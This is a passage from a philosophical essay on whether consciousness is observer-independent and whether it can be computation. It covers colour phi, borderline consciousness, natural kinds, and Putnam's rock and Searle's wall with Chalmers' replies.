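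Many researchers favour some form of delayed experience. *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* describes the proposal that perception comes in separate episodes, so that in colour phi people perceive nothing until the second flash has arrived and the brain has unconsciously organised the whole event. *Asynchrony in Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention* discusses a proposal that the visual system waits for about 80 milliseconds after a sudden change, combines what happened in that time and dates the result to the start of that period. The evidence for this is that when grey dots moved, stopped and then took on a colour, people reported seeing them in that colour while they were moving.

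A delay of 80 milliseconds is easier to accept than one of 200, but it would be too short to explain colour phi. Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, defend a much longer delay. They showed people a vertical line followed by pairs of lines on either side, which looks like two streams spreading outwards. In some trials, they shifted the lower half of one line slightly to the left or right. People see this shift in every line of the stream. If two lines are shifted in opposite directions, people can't report the two shifts separately, and they do no better than guessing when asked for the direction. They begin to notice the shifts separately only when the two are more than about 450 milliseconds apart.

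The experimenters also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. They could tell from the recordings when a shifted line had appeared, and could distinguish streams with two opposite shifts from streams with none, even though people could not report the separate shifts. Activity began at the back of the head about 200 milliseconds after the shifted line and changed to a different pattern further forward at around 400 to 600 milliseconds. Menétrey and colleagues propose that this change marks the transition from unconscious processing to conscious perception.

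This bears on Dennett and Kinsbourne's claim that any line between unconscious and conscious processing would be arbitrary, since a sharp change in brain activity would be a natural place to draw one. But a defender of revised memory can accept all the recordings and hold that people briefly experienced each shift and then forgot it. The experimenters call the early activity unconscious because people couldn't report the separate shifts when they pressed a button at the end of the trial, but if the revised-memory account is right, we shouldn't trust those reports. The later pattern might also have more to do with deciding what to report than with experience.

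In *The color phi phenomenon*, Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021) question whether the illusion has any special connection with consciousness. They found the same effect in a small artificial neural network that nobody had trained to produce it, so it may be a by-product of how such networks process signals over time. This finding supports Dennett and Kinsbourne on one point, since the network needs no inner editor to insert the missing frames, but it doesn't tell us what a person experiences 180 milliseconds after the first flash.

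### How well people know their own experience

Colour phi involves very short times, but people also seem to misjudge experiences that last much longer. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that we are often wrong about our current experience, even when we attend to it carefully. In one of his examples, many people believe they see a wide scene clearly, with a little blur at the edges. But if you keep your eyes straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, you can't make out its suit until it is almost in front of you. People who try this often decide they were wrong about how much of their visual experience was clear.

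Dennett and Kinsbourne mention a similar case in which someone briefly sees a group of letters. She insists that all of them were clear and distinct, yet she can name only some. She may have experienced every letter clearly and forgotten most of them, or she may have had only a general impression of clear letters.

If people are wrong about such things, then McLean's claim that nobody can be confused about their own experience is false, at least as a claim about what people believe. Such mistakes also count against using the subject's judgement to support his premise. But they don't refute the premise, because a person can be wrong about how clear her visual field is only if there is a fact about how clear it is, and that is the kind of fact the premise describes.

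One commenter on McLean's essay suggested a more extreme counterexample, Cotard's syndrome, a rare condition in which people may insist that they are dead or do not exist. If such a patient sincerely denied having any visual experience while looking at her doctor, she would apparently be wrong about the claim McLean thinks is safest. But a patient who says she is dead may still agree that she sees the doctor. Even a sincere denial would not contradict the other half of McLean's claim, that anyone to whom it *seems* that she is having an experience is having one.

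Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, argues that realism about experience faces a more serious problem than subjects' occasional mistakes about what they experience. He separates an experience from the subject's awareness of it, and claims that realism is incoherent however we combine the two.

Suppose first that awareness can be mistaken. Shabasson imagines a chamber with two settings. The first puts you in agony for ten minutes but makes you aware of it as intense pleasure. The second gives you intense pleasure but makes you aware of it as agony. He bets that you would choose the first. If so, you care only about how your awareness presents things, not about the supposed experience behind it.

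Awareness has to be awareness *of* something, so if we drop the experience and keep only the awareness, there is nothing left for it to be about. Against keeping only the experience, Shabasson asks us to imagine an anaesthetic that leaves your pain in place but stops you from being aware of it at all. You would have no reason to prefer an ordinary anaesthetic, which suggests that a pain you are wholly unaware of isn't a pain.

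The remaining option is McLean's view that experience always comes with awareness that can't be mistaken. Shabasson objects that this makes any definition of experience circular. Something would count as an experience partly because its subject knows it is one, but to check whether she knows this, we would first have to check whether it is one. He compares this to defining a cow as anything that Prince Charles knows to be a cow. Since no coherent option is left, he concludes that illusionism is probably true.

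I think the argument about circularity fails. Suppose there were a being who necessarily existed and necessarily knew everything. This being would necessarily know of every cow that it was a cow, but biologists could still define cows without mentioning the being. In the same way, other features of an experience might make it an experience and also guarantee that its subject knows about it. Shabasson says that if these other features were enough, someone could have an experience without knowing it, but that doesn't follow if the features guarantee the knowledge.

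The chamber is more persuasive, but it requires someone to mistake ten minutes of agony for pleasure. A realist can deny that this is possible and still hold that people misjudge how clear the edge of their visual field is. Shabasson counts awareness as fallible if it could ever be wrong about anything, so this moderate position isn't a separate option among his four. His argument still requires McLean to explain what makes awareness so reliable about pain if it isn't reliable about everything.

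### Two experiences in one brain

Another commenter on McLean's essay proposed that René and Daniel might both be right, because two experiences could occur in your brain at once, one matching each printout. The experience of the tomato would not include the smell of toast, but another subject in your brain could still be smelling it.

McLean admitted that he had no good answer to this, except that it is unintuitive and in some sense violates Occam's razor, the rule against assuming more things than we need. Introspection can't help him, because you can use it to tell what your own experience includes, but not to rule out another experience in the same brain. Daniel's printout is wrong if it describes the experience of the person reading it. But if it means only that an experience of burnt toast is occurring somewhere in this brain, that person's view of the tomato is no evidence against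 it.

Under this proposal, the premise about consciousness still holds. There is an observer-independent fact about which experiences your brain has, and it has both. The functionalist can then say that your brain really performs both computations and that each produces its own experience. McLean relied on the contradiction that a device would both be in pain and not be in pain. Now one experience in the device is painful and another is not, which is no more contradictory than one person in a room having a headache and another feeling fine.

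A similar idea came up in the debate over Dennett and Kinsbourne's theory. If the brain identifies colour, motion and shape in different places, perhaps each of these events is conscious separately. *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, their reply to commentators, objects that we would then expect either a jumbled stream of consciousness or several selves in one head. But that idea at least gives each experience its own part of the brain, whereas with René and Daniel, a single process in one set of neurons would have to produce two experiences just because two mappings fit it. McLean's materialism allows this, since it requires only that the physical facts determine the experiences, and one set of facts could determine two.

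A third commenter suggested why we never notice the extra experiences. We test a detector by comparing its printout with what the subject says, so the computation connected in the right way to her eyes, memory and mouth will always look like the correct one, and any others will go unreported. A functionalist could go further and say there is no experience without these connections. Then Daniel's mapping would be wrong, but whether there is an experience would partly depend on how the process is connected to things outside it.

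The more mappings fit a brain equally well, the harder the proposal is to accept. Two experiences in one head would be surprising but perhaps acceptable. If billions of mappings fit, the functionalist is committed to billions of experiences, almost none of which anyone will ever report. To rule out even a second experience, McLean has to add the premise that a single physical process produces at most one, and the subject can't confirm that premise by attending to her own experience.

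## The half-asleep sleeper: whether consciousness has borderline cases

One commenter on McLean's essay sometimes turns off an alarm and goes back to sleep. Usually the commenter knows at the time what the noise is and remembers the episode later. On rare mornings, the commenter remembers only fumbling with some object that made a noise, and about as often remembers nothing. If turning off the alarm meant pressing a button labelled "I am having conscious experience", the commenter thinks it would be open to interpretation whether the label was true on the mornings that left no memory.

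McLean replied that he was talking about phenomenal consciousness, not the ability to report it, but the commenter meant phenomenal consciousness too. A person who pokes at a loud object without recognising it is already very different from the same person wide awake, and the difference is presumably greater on mornings the person later forgets. McLean then said he would trust the half-awake person's answer if they could introspect as well as when awake and had enough self-control to act on the result. He admitted that the case affected his intuition a little.

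His condition covers only the clear cases. Someone who can wonder whether he is conscious, and decide that he is, must be having an experience. But when a half-asleep person presses the button on his alarm, sometimes nobody, including him, can say whether he wondered at all.

The missing memory doesn't settle whether the sleeper was conscious, since people forget dreams too. There may be a fact about those mornings that nobody can recover. The commenter expected this reply, and objected that the two of them may hardly disagree if McLean can't name the right criterion or say what would count as evidence for it. But they do disagree, since only McLean thinks there is a fact. The sleeper may instead be a borderline case, like a man who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

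If the half-asleep sleeper is a borderline case of consciousness, it doesn't follow that his experience depends on an observer, so calling it "up to interpretation" is misleading. Baldness has borderline cases, but nobody's interpretation makes a man bald. Nor does dependence on people imply vagueness, since money depends on people and can still have an exact boundary, as when a central bank withdraws a banknote at midnight. Observers might be free to describe the sleeper as conscious or not, but they would not be free to describe someone who is wide awake with toothache as unconscious.

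How much freedom speakers have in applying a vague word depends on what vagueness is. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, lists four theories. Vagueness may arise because we haven't decided exactly how to use a word, because the word's boundary shifts with a speaker's judgements in each context, because we don't know where an exact boundary lies, or because the world itself is indeterminate. The context theory brings vagueness closest to observer-relativity, but even on that theory the speaker moves only the word's boundary and doesn't change the sleeper's state.

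### The argument from sharp boundaries

Vagueness matters here because it offers a second route from the objectivity of consciousness to the rejection of computation, one that doesn't mention observers:

1. It is always definite whether a system is having an experience.
2. It is not always definite whether a physical device is in a given computational state.
3. So having an experience is not being in a computational state.

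Suppose that a chip treats a voltage below 0.3 volts as a 0 and a voltage above 0.7 volts as a 1. Suppose also that pain consists in running a certain program, and that a device with this chip runs it only if one particular transistor is in state 1. We can then line up 1,001 copies of the device, identical except that this transistor is at 0 volts in the first copy, 0.001 in the next, and so on up to 1 volt. The first 300 are definitely not running the program and the last 300 definitely are, but the chip's conventions don't determine whether the 401 in the middle are running it.

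If being in pain is the same thing as running the program, there is also no answer to whether those 401 devices are in pain. But if pain is always definitely present or absent, then somewhere in the line one device is in pain and its neighbor, which differs by a thousandth of a volt, is not. We can't tell from the program where this happens. Philosophers call such a line a sorites series, after the old puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap.

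In an online discussion, Mitchell Porter made the argument with molecules instead of volts. Suppose a flash of red in someone's visual field goes with a brain process involving many copies of some molecule. A single copy isn't enough to produce the flash, but 1,000 copies are. Porter imagines 1,000 people, numbered by how many copies each has. Functionalists tend to say there needn't be an exact threshold, but then they must accept that there is no exact fact about whether person 234 or person 569 sees red, which Porter finds absurd. An engineer can ignore a transistor that holds 569 electrons when it should hold none or 1,000, because this almost never happens in a working machine, but a theory of consciousness has to cover every physically possible state.

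Someone objected that the red might get stronger along the line. Porter answered that each person would still have an exact degree of redness, so any law connecting brains with experiences must be exact. The original problem also remains at the bottom of the scale, where someone with no red stands next to someone with the faintest red.

His choice of a *flash of red* weakens the argument. Person 569 might definitely be having an experience even if it is vague whether the experience counts as red. Simon, who believes that consciousness has no borderline cases, accepts in *Vagueness and Zombies* that it can be vague whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle. The argument needs a case in which it is vague whether there is any experience at all.

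A bigger problem for McLean is that Porter's molecules aren't computational states. The same series can be built for any theory that ties experience to large numbers of neurons, ions or cells, including the biological theories that critics of functionalism tend to prefer. Porter accepts this and suggests that consciousness belongs to a quantum-entangled system somewhere in the brain, with exactly defined physical properties. If McLean used this argument, he would, as a materialist, have to find a similarly exact property or accept that one extra molecule can switch on an experience for no further reason.

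### Why the boundary might be sharp

People often compare consciousness to a light. A review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarks that a dim light is still definitely a light. Likewise, a groggy experience is still an experience. On the mornings when the sleeper remembers fumbling with a noisy object, he was confused but definitely conscious.

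Michael Antony tried to turn this intuition into an argument. He holds that to understand a vague concept such as baldness, we must be able to imagine a series of cases that runs from clear non-instances through borderline ones to clear instances, with something that varies gradually along the way. For baldness it is the amount of hair, but nothing seems suitable for consciousness. It can't be having a point of view, since anything with a point of view is already conscious. It can't be the number of active neurons either, because a connection to neurons isn't part of our concept of consciousness.

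Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, replies that we may not fully understand our own concept of consciousness. People in 1500 could talk about gold and living things, but they might have thought that lead shades gradually into gold and that the line between living and non-living things is sharp. The truth turned out to be closer to the reverse. Antony's argument may therefore reveal only a gap in our present understanding.

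Simon's argument is more careful. He claims that whenever something is a borderline case of a word, some true description of it would show a fully competent speaker why. Among ordinary European men, a man who is 5 feet 10 inches is a borderline case of "tall", and his height shows why. Simon then appeals to zombies, imaginary beings that are physically just like us but have no experience. If we can coherently conceive of zombies, then we can suppose that anything fitting a description of the sleeper's neurons, however detailed, is a zombie and so definitely not conscious. No physical description could therefore show that the sleeper is a borderline case.

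Describing the case in terms of experience doesn't help either. Calling the sleeper "borderline conscious" only asserts the conclusion. Tye once suggested the case of a person who listens to quieter and quieter sounds until she can't tell whether she heard one. Simon replies that there could still be an exact point at which she stops hearing them, even if she can't find it. Similarly, the sleeper may have experienced the alarm and forgotten it, or had no experience of it, and nothing in the story shows that he was in between.

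This is a convincing objection to that story, but as a proof that there are no borderline cases, it depends on the claim that competent speakers could always recognise what makes a case borderline. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to accept this claim for consciousness, and materialists have a particular reason to doubt it. If experience is a physical process in the way that heat is molecular motion, we should expect to discover its boundaries by investigation, and we might learn very little about them from our grasp of the word "conscious". Simon himself allows an exception. If matter has an inner nature that physics leaves out, and this nature explains consciousness, we might one day describe borderline cases in words we don't yet have.

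Tye later changed his mind. Schwitzgebel recalls in a blog post, *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), that Tye had earlier defended the view that consciousness is vague. Tye now thinks that consciousness must be vague if it depends on brain states, but that it can't be vague, because we can't conceive of a borderline case. To resolve this, he posits a further property, consciousness*, which has no borderline cases and belongs to all matter. An animal is conscious when matter with this property is arranged in the right way, and it can be vague whether the arrangement is right. That is a lot to assume for a solution that still leaves some animals neither definitely conscious nor definitely not, which is what Tye says we can't conceive of.

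### Why it might not be

Schwitzgebel starts from four options. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or there is a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious things, or there are borderline cases. Few people accept either of the first two, so he concentrates on the sharp line.

Most scientific theories of consciousness base it on something that comes in degrees. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to processes such as memory, speech and planning. It would be strange if information had to reach an exact number of these processes to become conscious.

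A defender of the sharp line can answer that gradual causes sometimes have sudden effects, as when cooling water freezes. But freezing takes time, and many properties of the water change together. If becoming conscious were a similarly dramatic change, we would expect memory, attention and control of behaviour to change with it every time. Schwitzgebel argues that the evidence from sleep, anaesthesia, infant development and other animals doesn't support this. If experience can begin suddenly while memory, attention and control hardly change, it is hard to see what experience does or how anyone could detect it. The distinct change in brain activity that Menétrey and colleagues recorded doesn't contradict Schwitzgebel, who accepts that the transition is often sudden and denies only that it always is.

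Perhaps consciousness switches on sharply but starts with a minimal experience, just as having one penny is definitely different from having no money, though it buys almost nothing. Schwitzgebel objects that it is difficult to find a creature with so little consciousness. A lizard has complex vision, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably sees more than a single grey dot. The same argument applies to ants and snails, so the search for minimal consciousness moves towards things as simple as a thermostat. A half-awake human brain is even less likely than these animals to have only the simplest possible experience.

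Even if human brains never enter borderline states of consciousness, machines might be built that do. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel points out that an AI system could make information available to some of its processes and not others, with no sudden step from local to global availability.

The obvious objection to borderline cases is that nobody can imagine being half-conscious. When we try, we imagine either a faint experience or nothing. Schwitzgebel replies that we can't imagine what a borderline state is like because there is nothing definite that it is like. He compares the objection to a schoolchild's rejection of imaginary numbers on the grounds that nobody can count 3*i* sheep.

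This explains why borderline consciousness would seem impossible even if it existed, but it isn't evidence that borderline consciousness exists. To argue that it does, Schwitzgebel relies on his four options and on the assumption that consciousness arises from ordinary natural processes. He concedes that someone who is more confident of the sharp line than of this assumption can use the same argument to reject the assumption. Porter does roughly that when he looks for an exact quantum property.

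If Schwitzgebel is right, the argument from sharp boundaries loses its first premise. A functionalist can even say that the theory predicts vague experience, since the 401 devices would be borderline cases both of running the program and of being in pain. But McLean's own argument survives, because he can admit that there is no fact about the forgotten mornings and still insist that there is one about a person with toothache. If one mapping implies that this person is definitely in pain and an equally good one implies that she definitely isn't, the functionalist can't attribute the conflict to vagueness.

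Vagueness may also deprive functionalists of one of their best arguments. David Chalmers imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. If the final silicon brain had no experience, her experience would have to fade or vanish during the process while she went on describing it as vivid. Chalmers thought this implausible and concluded that the silicon brain would be conscious. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, argues that we can resist this conclusion if consciousness has vague boundaries and conscious brain activity has a certain holistic structure. He acknowledges that both assumptions are controversial, but a functionalist who uses vagueness to answer Porter has already accepted the first.

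### One natural kind or several

McLean calls consciousness a natural kind. Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, defend a way of studying it as a natural kind that does not guarantee an exact boundary or favour physics over computation. They model their approach on the study of hepatitis. Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from signs such as jaundice and fever. Researchers then noticed that the signs and patterns of infection fell into groups, and traced the groups to different viruses. Doctors now use tests for the viruses to correct diagnoses based on the old signs.

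For consciousness, the signs would include verbal report, deliberate action and the kinds of learning that seem to require awareness. Researchers would find out which of these occur together, then look for an explanation. Bayne and Shea say the explanation could be a shared computational property, the electrochemical behaviour of neurons, or the way brains are built. Consciousness could therefore be both a natural kind and computational. They add that natural kinds can have borderline cases, as life does, so there may be no answer to whether some creatures are conscious.

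Critics doubt that the method can find the right kind. Ian Phillips objects that researchers disagree too much at the outset about the signs of consciousness. Bayne and Shea reply that the signs overlap a good deal, and that groups starting from different signs may still converge on the same underlying property. Taylor (2022), in *Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness*, raises the more specific problem that researchers may wrongly leave a sign off the list.

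In one experiment he discusses, researchers briefly show people a word such as "hospital" and ask them to complete "hos-" with any *other* word. If someone writes "hospital", researchers usually conclude that she did not consciously see it. But she may have consciously seen it and been too unsure to rule it out. People avoid the word more often when offered money, which supports this. If this explanation is right, researchers have mistaken an effect of conscious perception for an effect of unconscious processing. Enough errors like this could lead them to find the property that is consciousness and classify it as something else.

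They would be most at risk if the signs had two underlying causes, with one brain property explaining some of the signs and another, which makes information available for report, explaining the rest. Taylor describes two readings of such a result. On Nicholas Shea's reading, the first property is consciousness and the second is only our access to it. On a reading that Phillips suggests, the first property is a stage before consciousness, and consciousness begins only with access. Both readings are consistent with every correlation in the data.

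Chin thinks this situation is likely to arise, and that more data won't always resolve it. If scientists studying clearly conscious creatures find several overlapping kinds, each of which includes all those creatures, they can't tell from the sample which kind is consciousness. The kinds differ in which disputed cases they include, so an octopus, a late-stage foetus or a machine might belong to one but not another.

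David Papineau concludes from the same difficulty that the meaning of "conscious" may not determine whether it refers to a type of brain state or to the functional state that always accompanies that brain state in humans. He compares it to an old word for whale oil. When traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked the same, there may have been no fact about whether the word applied to it, because nobody had needed to decide whether the word meant the chemical or anything with the same use. If so, a silicon copy of a person would be an indeterminate case of consciousness, even if nothing about it was halfway along a scale.

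Schwitzgebel doubts this because he thinks that our own experiences share one obvious property, and that the word refers to that property whether or not we know what it consists in. Papineau's materialism also raises an awkward question, since he holds that experience is identical to a material property but that no particular material property is definitely the one. If Papineau is right anyway, the premise about consciousness fails for the silicon copy, and we can't confidently say whether its computations are enough for experience.

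Chin is less pessimistic. He argues that different groups of scientists may each stipulate which of the overlapping kinds they mean by "consciousness", within limits set by the evidence, as he believes biologists may do with "species". Chalmers had already objected to this sort of proposal, arguing that we can't define a mouse's experience into or out of existence. Chin need not claim that we can, because a stipulation changes what the word refers to, not the mouse. But if one of the kinds were computational and another were not, "consciousness is computation" would be true in one laboratory's usage and false in another's, even if the two agreed about everything that happens in a brain.

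## Searle's wall and Putnam's rock: whether any object can be read as running any program

McLean's other premise is that there is no observer-independent fact about which computation a physical system performs. He supports it with three thought experiments, about a wall, a rock and a bag of popcorn. The wall comes from a 1990 address to American philosophers, in which Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program of the time.

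### From symbols to the wall

Searle starts from Alan Turing's definition of a computing machine. Turing's machine can change a 0 on its tape to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, and it can move the tape one square left or right. A program specifies which of these it does under which conditions. But a home computer contains voltages that engineers have agreed to treat as 0s and 1s, not a tape with symbols on it. Cogs or water pipes could also represent the 0s and 1s, and Searle quotes other writers who suggest gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, or pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine.

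Functionalists welcome this freedom, but Searle thinks it should worry them. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it has to produce a certain physical effect, which is why nobody proposes to make one out of pigeons. A computer, he argues, only needs states that someone can label 0 and 1, with the right transitions between them. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. To compute is to manipulate symbols according to rules.
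2. Nothing is a symbol because of its physics alone. Someone has to treat it as one.
3. Someone could treat the states of any object as symbols, so every object is a digital computer under some description.
4. For any program, some sufficiently complex object contains a pattern of events with the same structure as the program. Among the movements of the molecules in a wall, one pattern matches WordStar.
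5. If the wall is big enough, it also contains a pattern that matches any program a brain runs.

The conclusion is that everything, or at least every big enough thing, computes everything. Searle readily gives this up. He thinks a tighter definition of computation could probably block it, for example by requiring causal relations among the program's states, or a mechanism that someone can program and control. He still holds the weaker claim in step 2, that computation is observer-relative. Even if only laptops and brains met the tighter definition, he would say that their states count as computational only because someone interprets them that way.

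So showing that the wall doesn't run WordStar isn't enough to answer Searle. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's numbered outline, *Searle's Argument*, derives the weaker claim, that symbols are not intrinsic to physics, from the stronger one, that anything can be viewed as manipulating symbols. On that version, a tighter definition would remove the support for both claims. But in his own text Searle argues in the opposite direction, that anything can be a computer because being a symbol was never a physical feature.

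Searle grants that some patterns exist whether or not anyone interprets them. He says we could no doubt discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a run of the text editor vi, just as we might find chair-shaped objects in nature. But he argues that we could not discover that the pattern was functioning as a computation.

This concession gives the functionalist most of what she needs, because if such patterns are there to be discovered, she can accept Searle's use of the word "computation" and still say that pain consists in the pattern. Searle would answer that a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the material it occurs in. He adds that nobody explains hammering by supposing that nails compute how far to travel into the wood. But these objections concern whether patterns explain anything, not whether they depend on an observer. For McLean's purposes, the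 weaker claim is a threat mainly if the patterns are as easy to find as the wall example suggests, and whether they are depends on the stronger claim.

Searle's use of "intrinsic" makes the two claims harder to separate. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, complains of an "exasperating proliferation of meanings" and lists three. Sometimes Searle means that the physical facts don't determine the syntactic ones, sometimes that we don't define syntax in physical terms, and most often that syntax isn't real, but only "as if" or observer-relative.

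A property can be independent of observers even if we don't define it in physical terms. We don't define "periodic" in terms of any particular material or force, since heartbeats, tides and traffic lights can all be periodic. Yet the physical facts about a heart determine whether its beat is periodic, and nobody has to assign it a period. The examples of pigeons and water pipes show, at most, that we don't define computation in physical terms. McLean needs the much stronger conclusion that computation depends on an observer.

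### Putnam's rock

Searle doesn't show how to find WordStar in the wall, but Putnam had already offered a proof of a similar claim in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), which argues against the functionalism he had once proposed. His theorem is that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, and a finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states, such as the bell-ringing counter. The automata in Putnam's basic version have no inputs or outputs. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) quotes his construction and applies it to a rock.

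Putnam's example is a machine with two states, A and B, each of which always leads to the other. Between 12:00 and 12:07 it should go through the sequence ABABABA, spending a minute in each state.

Now consider the rock's complete physical state at each instant, down to the last particle. Putnam argues that the rock is never in the same complete state twice, because it is exposed to radiation from natural clocks. Let s1 be the collection of all the complete states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s7. No complete state belongs to two collections. Putnam then groups the collections into two larger physical states, *a* and *b*:

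- *a* = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7
- *b* = s2 or s4 or s6

| Minute beginning | Collection | Physical state | State of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | *a* | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | *b* | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | *a* | A |
| 12:03 | s4 | *b* | B |
| 12:04 | s5 | *a* | A |
| 12:05 | s6 | *b* | B |
| 12:06 | s7 | *a* | A |

Philosophers call either-or states like *a* and *b* disjunctions. If the mapping pairs *a* with A and *b* with B, the rock follows the machine's table in every minute.

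The proof depends on the rock never being in the same state twice. If it were in the same state at 12:00 and 12:01, the mapping would have to pair that state with both A and B. Since it never is, we can assign any sequence of machine states to the minutes and define the disjunctions to fit. A longer program needs shorter intervals. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* points out in reply to McLean that a list of consecutive whole numbers would work as well as a rock, because the mapping only lists the steps of the computation.

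Chalmers doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could rule out a state like "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", so he doesn't rely on the obvious complaint that such a state is unnatural. The functionalist would need the distinction to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. Chalmers also rejects the complaint that Putnam's states change their definition from minute to minute. Putnam uses the times only to pick out the collections, whose members stay the same.

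Even if the theorem is correct, it doesn't quite support the premise about computation. A suitable mapping from the rock to the two-state machine exists independently of any observer, and so does a mapping to every other machine. If one true description of the right kind is enough for pain, then the rock is in pain, and it also has every other experience that a machine of this sort could have. That would be a disaster for functionalism, even though the rock's experiences wouldn't depend on who was looking at it.

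This also applies to the popcorn example in Johnson's *Against Functionalism* (2017), which criticises the Foundational Research Institute, a Berlin group that aimed to reduce suffering, including in future machines. Johnson asks us to imagine shaking a bag of popcorn. Under some contrived interpretation, the bag has just simulated someone being tortured, and under others it hasn't. He says that a computationalist has no clear answer to whether you tortured anyone, because you both did and did not. But the "did not" doesn't follow. If one mapping is enough for suffering, then you did torture someone, even if other interpretations are harmless.

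Johnson gives no construction of his own, so his example is only as strong as Putnam's or a similar one. It does show why the question matters, since anyone who wants to prevent suffering in machines needs some way to decide which machines suffer. Johnson thinks there is no principled way to derive a system's computations.

### The transitions that did not happen

Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock doesn't follow the machine's table. According to the table, *whenever* the machine is in A, it goes into B. Putnam has shown only that *b* followed *a* on one day. Chalmers requires the transition to be reliable, meaning that if the system were in *a*, however it got there, it would go into *b*. Block used the same requirement of correct counterfactual behaviour against the bucket, but Chalmers applies it to every transition between internal states.

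The rock fails it in two ways. First, even the transitions it made are unreliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have cooled and entered a complete state that belongs to none of the seven collections. Putnam had argued that a mathematically omniscient being could work out the rock's next state from its present one, but he allowed this being to know how the surroundings would affect the rock over the next minute. Chalmers objects that this is illegitimate because the question is whether the rock's present state determines what it does next.

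The rock also fails to match states that the machine has but never enters. Suppose the machine has a further state C, which leads to A, but never enters C on this run. Nothing in the rock corresponds to C or to its transition to A. Putnam has matched only a *trace* of the machine, the sequence of states it goes through on one run. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) bases its reply to Chalmers on the weaker result that every open system implements such a trace over a finite period. This result matters if the unused parts of a program can make no difference to experience.

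Putnam anticipated an appeal to counterfactuals and objected that counterfactuals rely on a vague notion of how similar other possible worlds are to ours. Chalmers answers that his condition requires the transition to occur in all circumstances, or perhaps nearly all, as we expect of a law of nature, so it doesn't involve comparing possible worlds for similarity.

Chalmers then shows how to repair the argument about the rock. Suppose the rock contains a *clock*, a part that goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whichever position someone puts it. He thinks most physical systems contain both, since even marks on a rock can serve as a dial. The table below shows how such a rock could implement the machine in which A leads to B, and both B and C lead to A.

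| | Clock state 1 | Clock state 2 | Clock state 3 | Clock state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dial at 1** | A | B | A | B |
| **Dial at 2** | C | A | B | A |

Wherever the rock starts, the next cell to the right gives the state that the machine should enter. The rule for C holds even if the dial always stays at 1, because the rock *would* have followed it if the dial had been at 2. If its clock never runs out of states, a rock like this implements every automaton without inputs.

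Chalmers accepts this result but thinks it shows only that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Their states form a line that ends in a loop, or a few such lines. A wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person does in a lifetime, but it would not be a cognitive system, because it could not go through any other sequence.

Requiring a system to have the right inputs and outputs helps less than we might hope. Putnam also argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs. For example, one device might output 0 for any number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. These seem to be very different computations, but by Putnam's argument each device implements both.

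But suppose the simple device also has a dial and a memory that records each input. Then every history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state, and we can pair that state with whatever state the prime-tester would be in after the same inputs. All the required counterfactuals hold, so the simple device implements the prime-tester. By the same reasoning, any two people disposed to behave alike would have the same mental states, as long as each carried a video camera and a dial. Functionalism would then hardly differ from behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

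### Why the parts have to be separate

Chalmers argues that the problem arises because the states of these automata have no internal structure. "C" is only a label, whereas a state of the brain consists of the states of billions of neurons that affect one another. He therefore turns to *combinatorial-state automata*, in which each state is a list of values, one for each component. The rules determine each component's next value, which may depend on the current values of all the others. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component, and the regions must follow the rules for every combination of values.

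To see what this adds, suppose there are two lamps, and once a minute each takes on the state the other was in. If the left lamp is off at first and the right one is on, they swap every minute. If we call "left off, right on" A and "left on, right off" B, the pair goes through ABABABA, the same sequence that Putnam found in the rock.

We can treat the lamps as two components, with the left half of the rock standing for the left lamp and the right half for the right lamp. To make a match as easy as possible, we assume that each half contains its own reliable clock. We can then label the rock's states so that they match the lamps' states throughout the actual run.

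| | Clock state 1 | Clock state 2 | Clock state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left half** | off | on | off |
| **Right half** | on | off | on |

But the rock also has to behave correctly for combinations that didn't occur. Suppose the left half were in its first state while the right half was in its second, so that both counted as off. Two lamps that copy each other would both stay off, but the two halves of the rock would move to their next clock states, and both would count as on.

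Different labels wouldn't help, because the left half goes from its first state to its second whatever the right half is doing, while the left lamp's next state has to depend on the right lamp. The left half's second state would therefore have to count as both on and off. Two lamps wired together in the right way pass the test. The halves of a real rock do affect each other, but they would have to do so in exactly the pattern the rules require. A rock or a wall seems very unlikely to do this by chance when there are billions of components, as in a brain.

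Chalmers acknowledges a loophole. If every region of a system recorded the previous states of all the regions at each step, each region would carry enough information for us to label it however the automaton required. But with three regions, every record would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. No such system could run for long in our universe. Chalmers thinks it shouldn't count as an implementation anyway, but he leaves open what further condition would exclude it. A functionalist who holds that computation guarantees experience as a matter of logic, not just under the actual laws of nature, needs to find such a condition.

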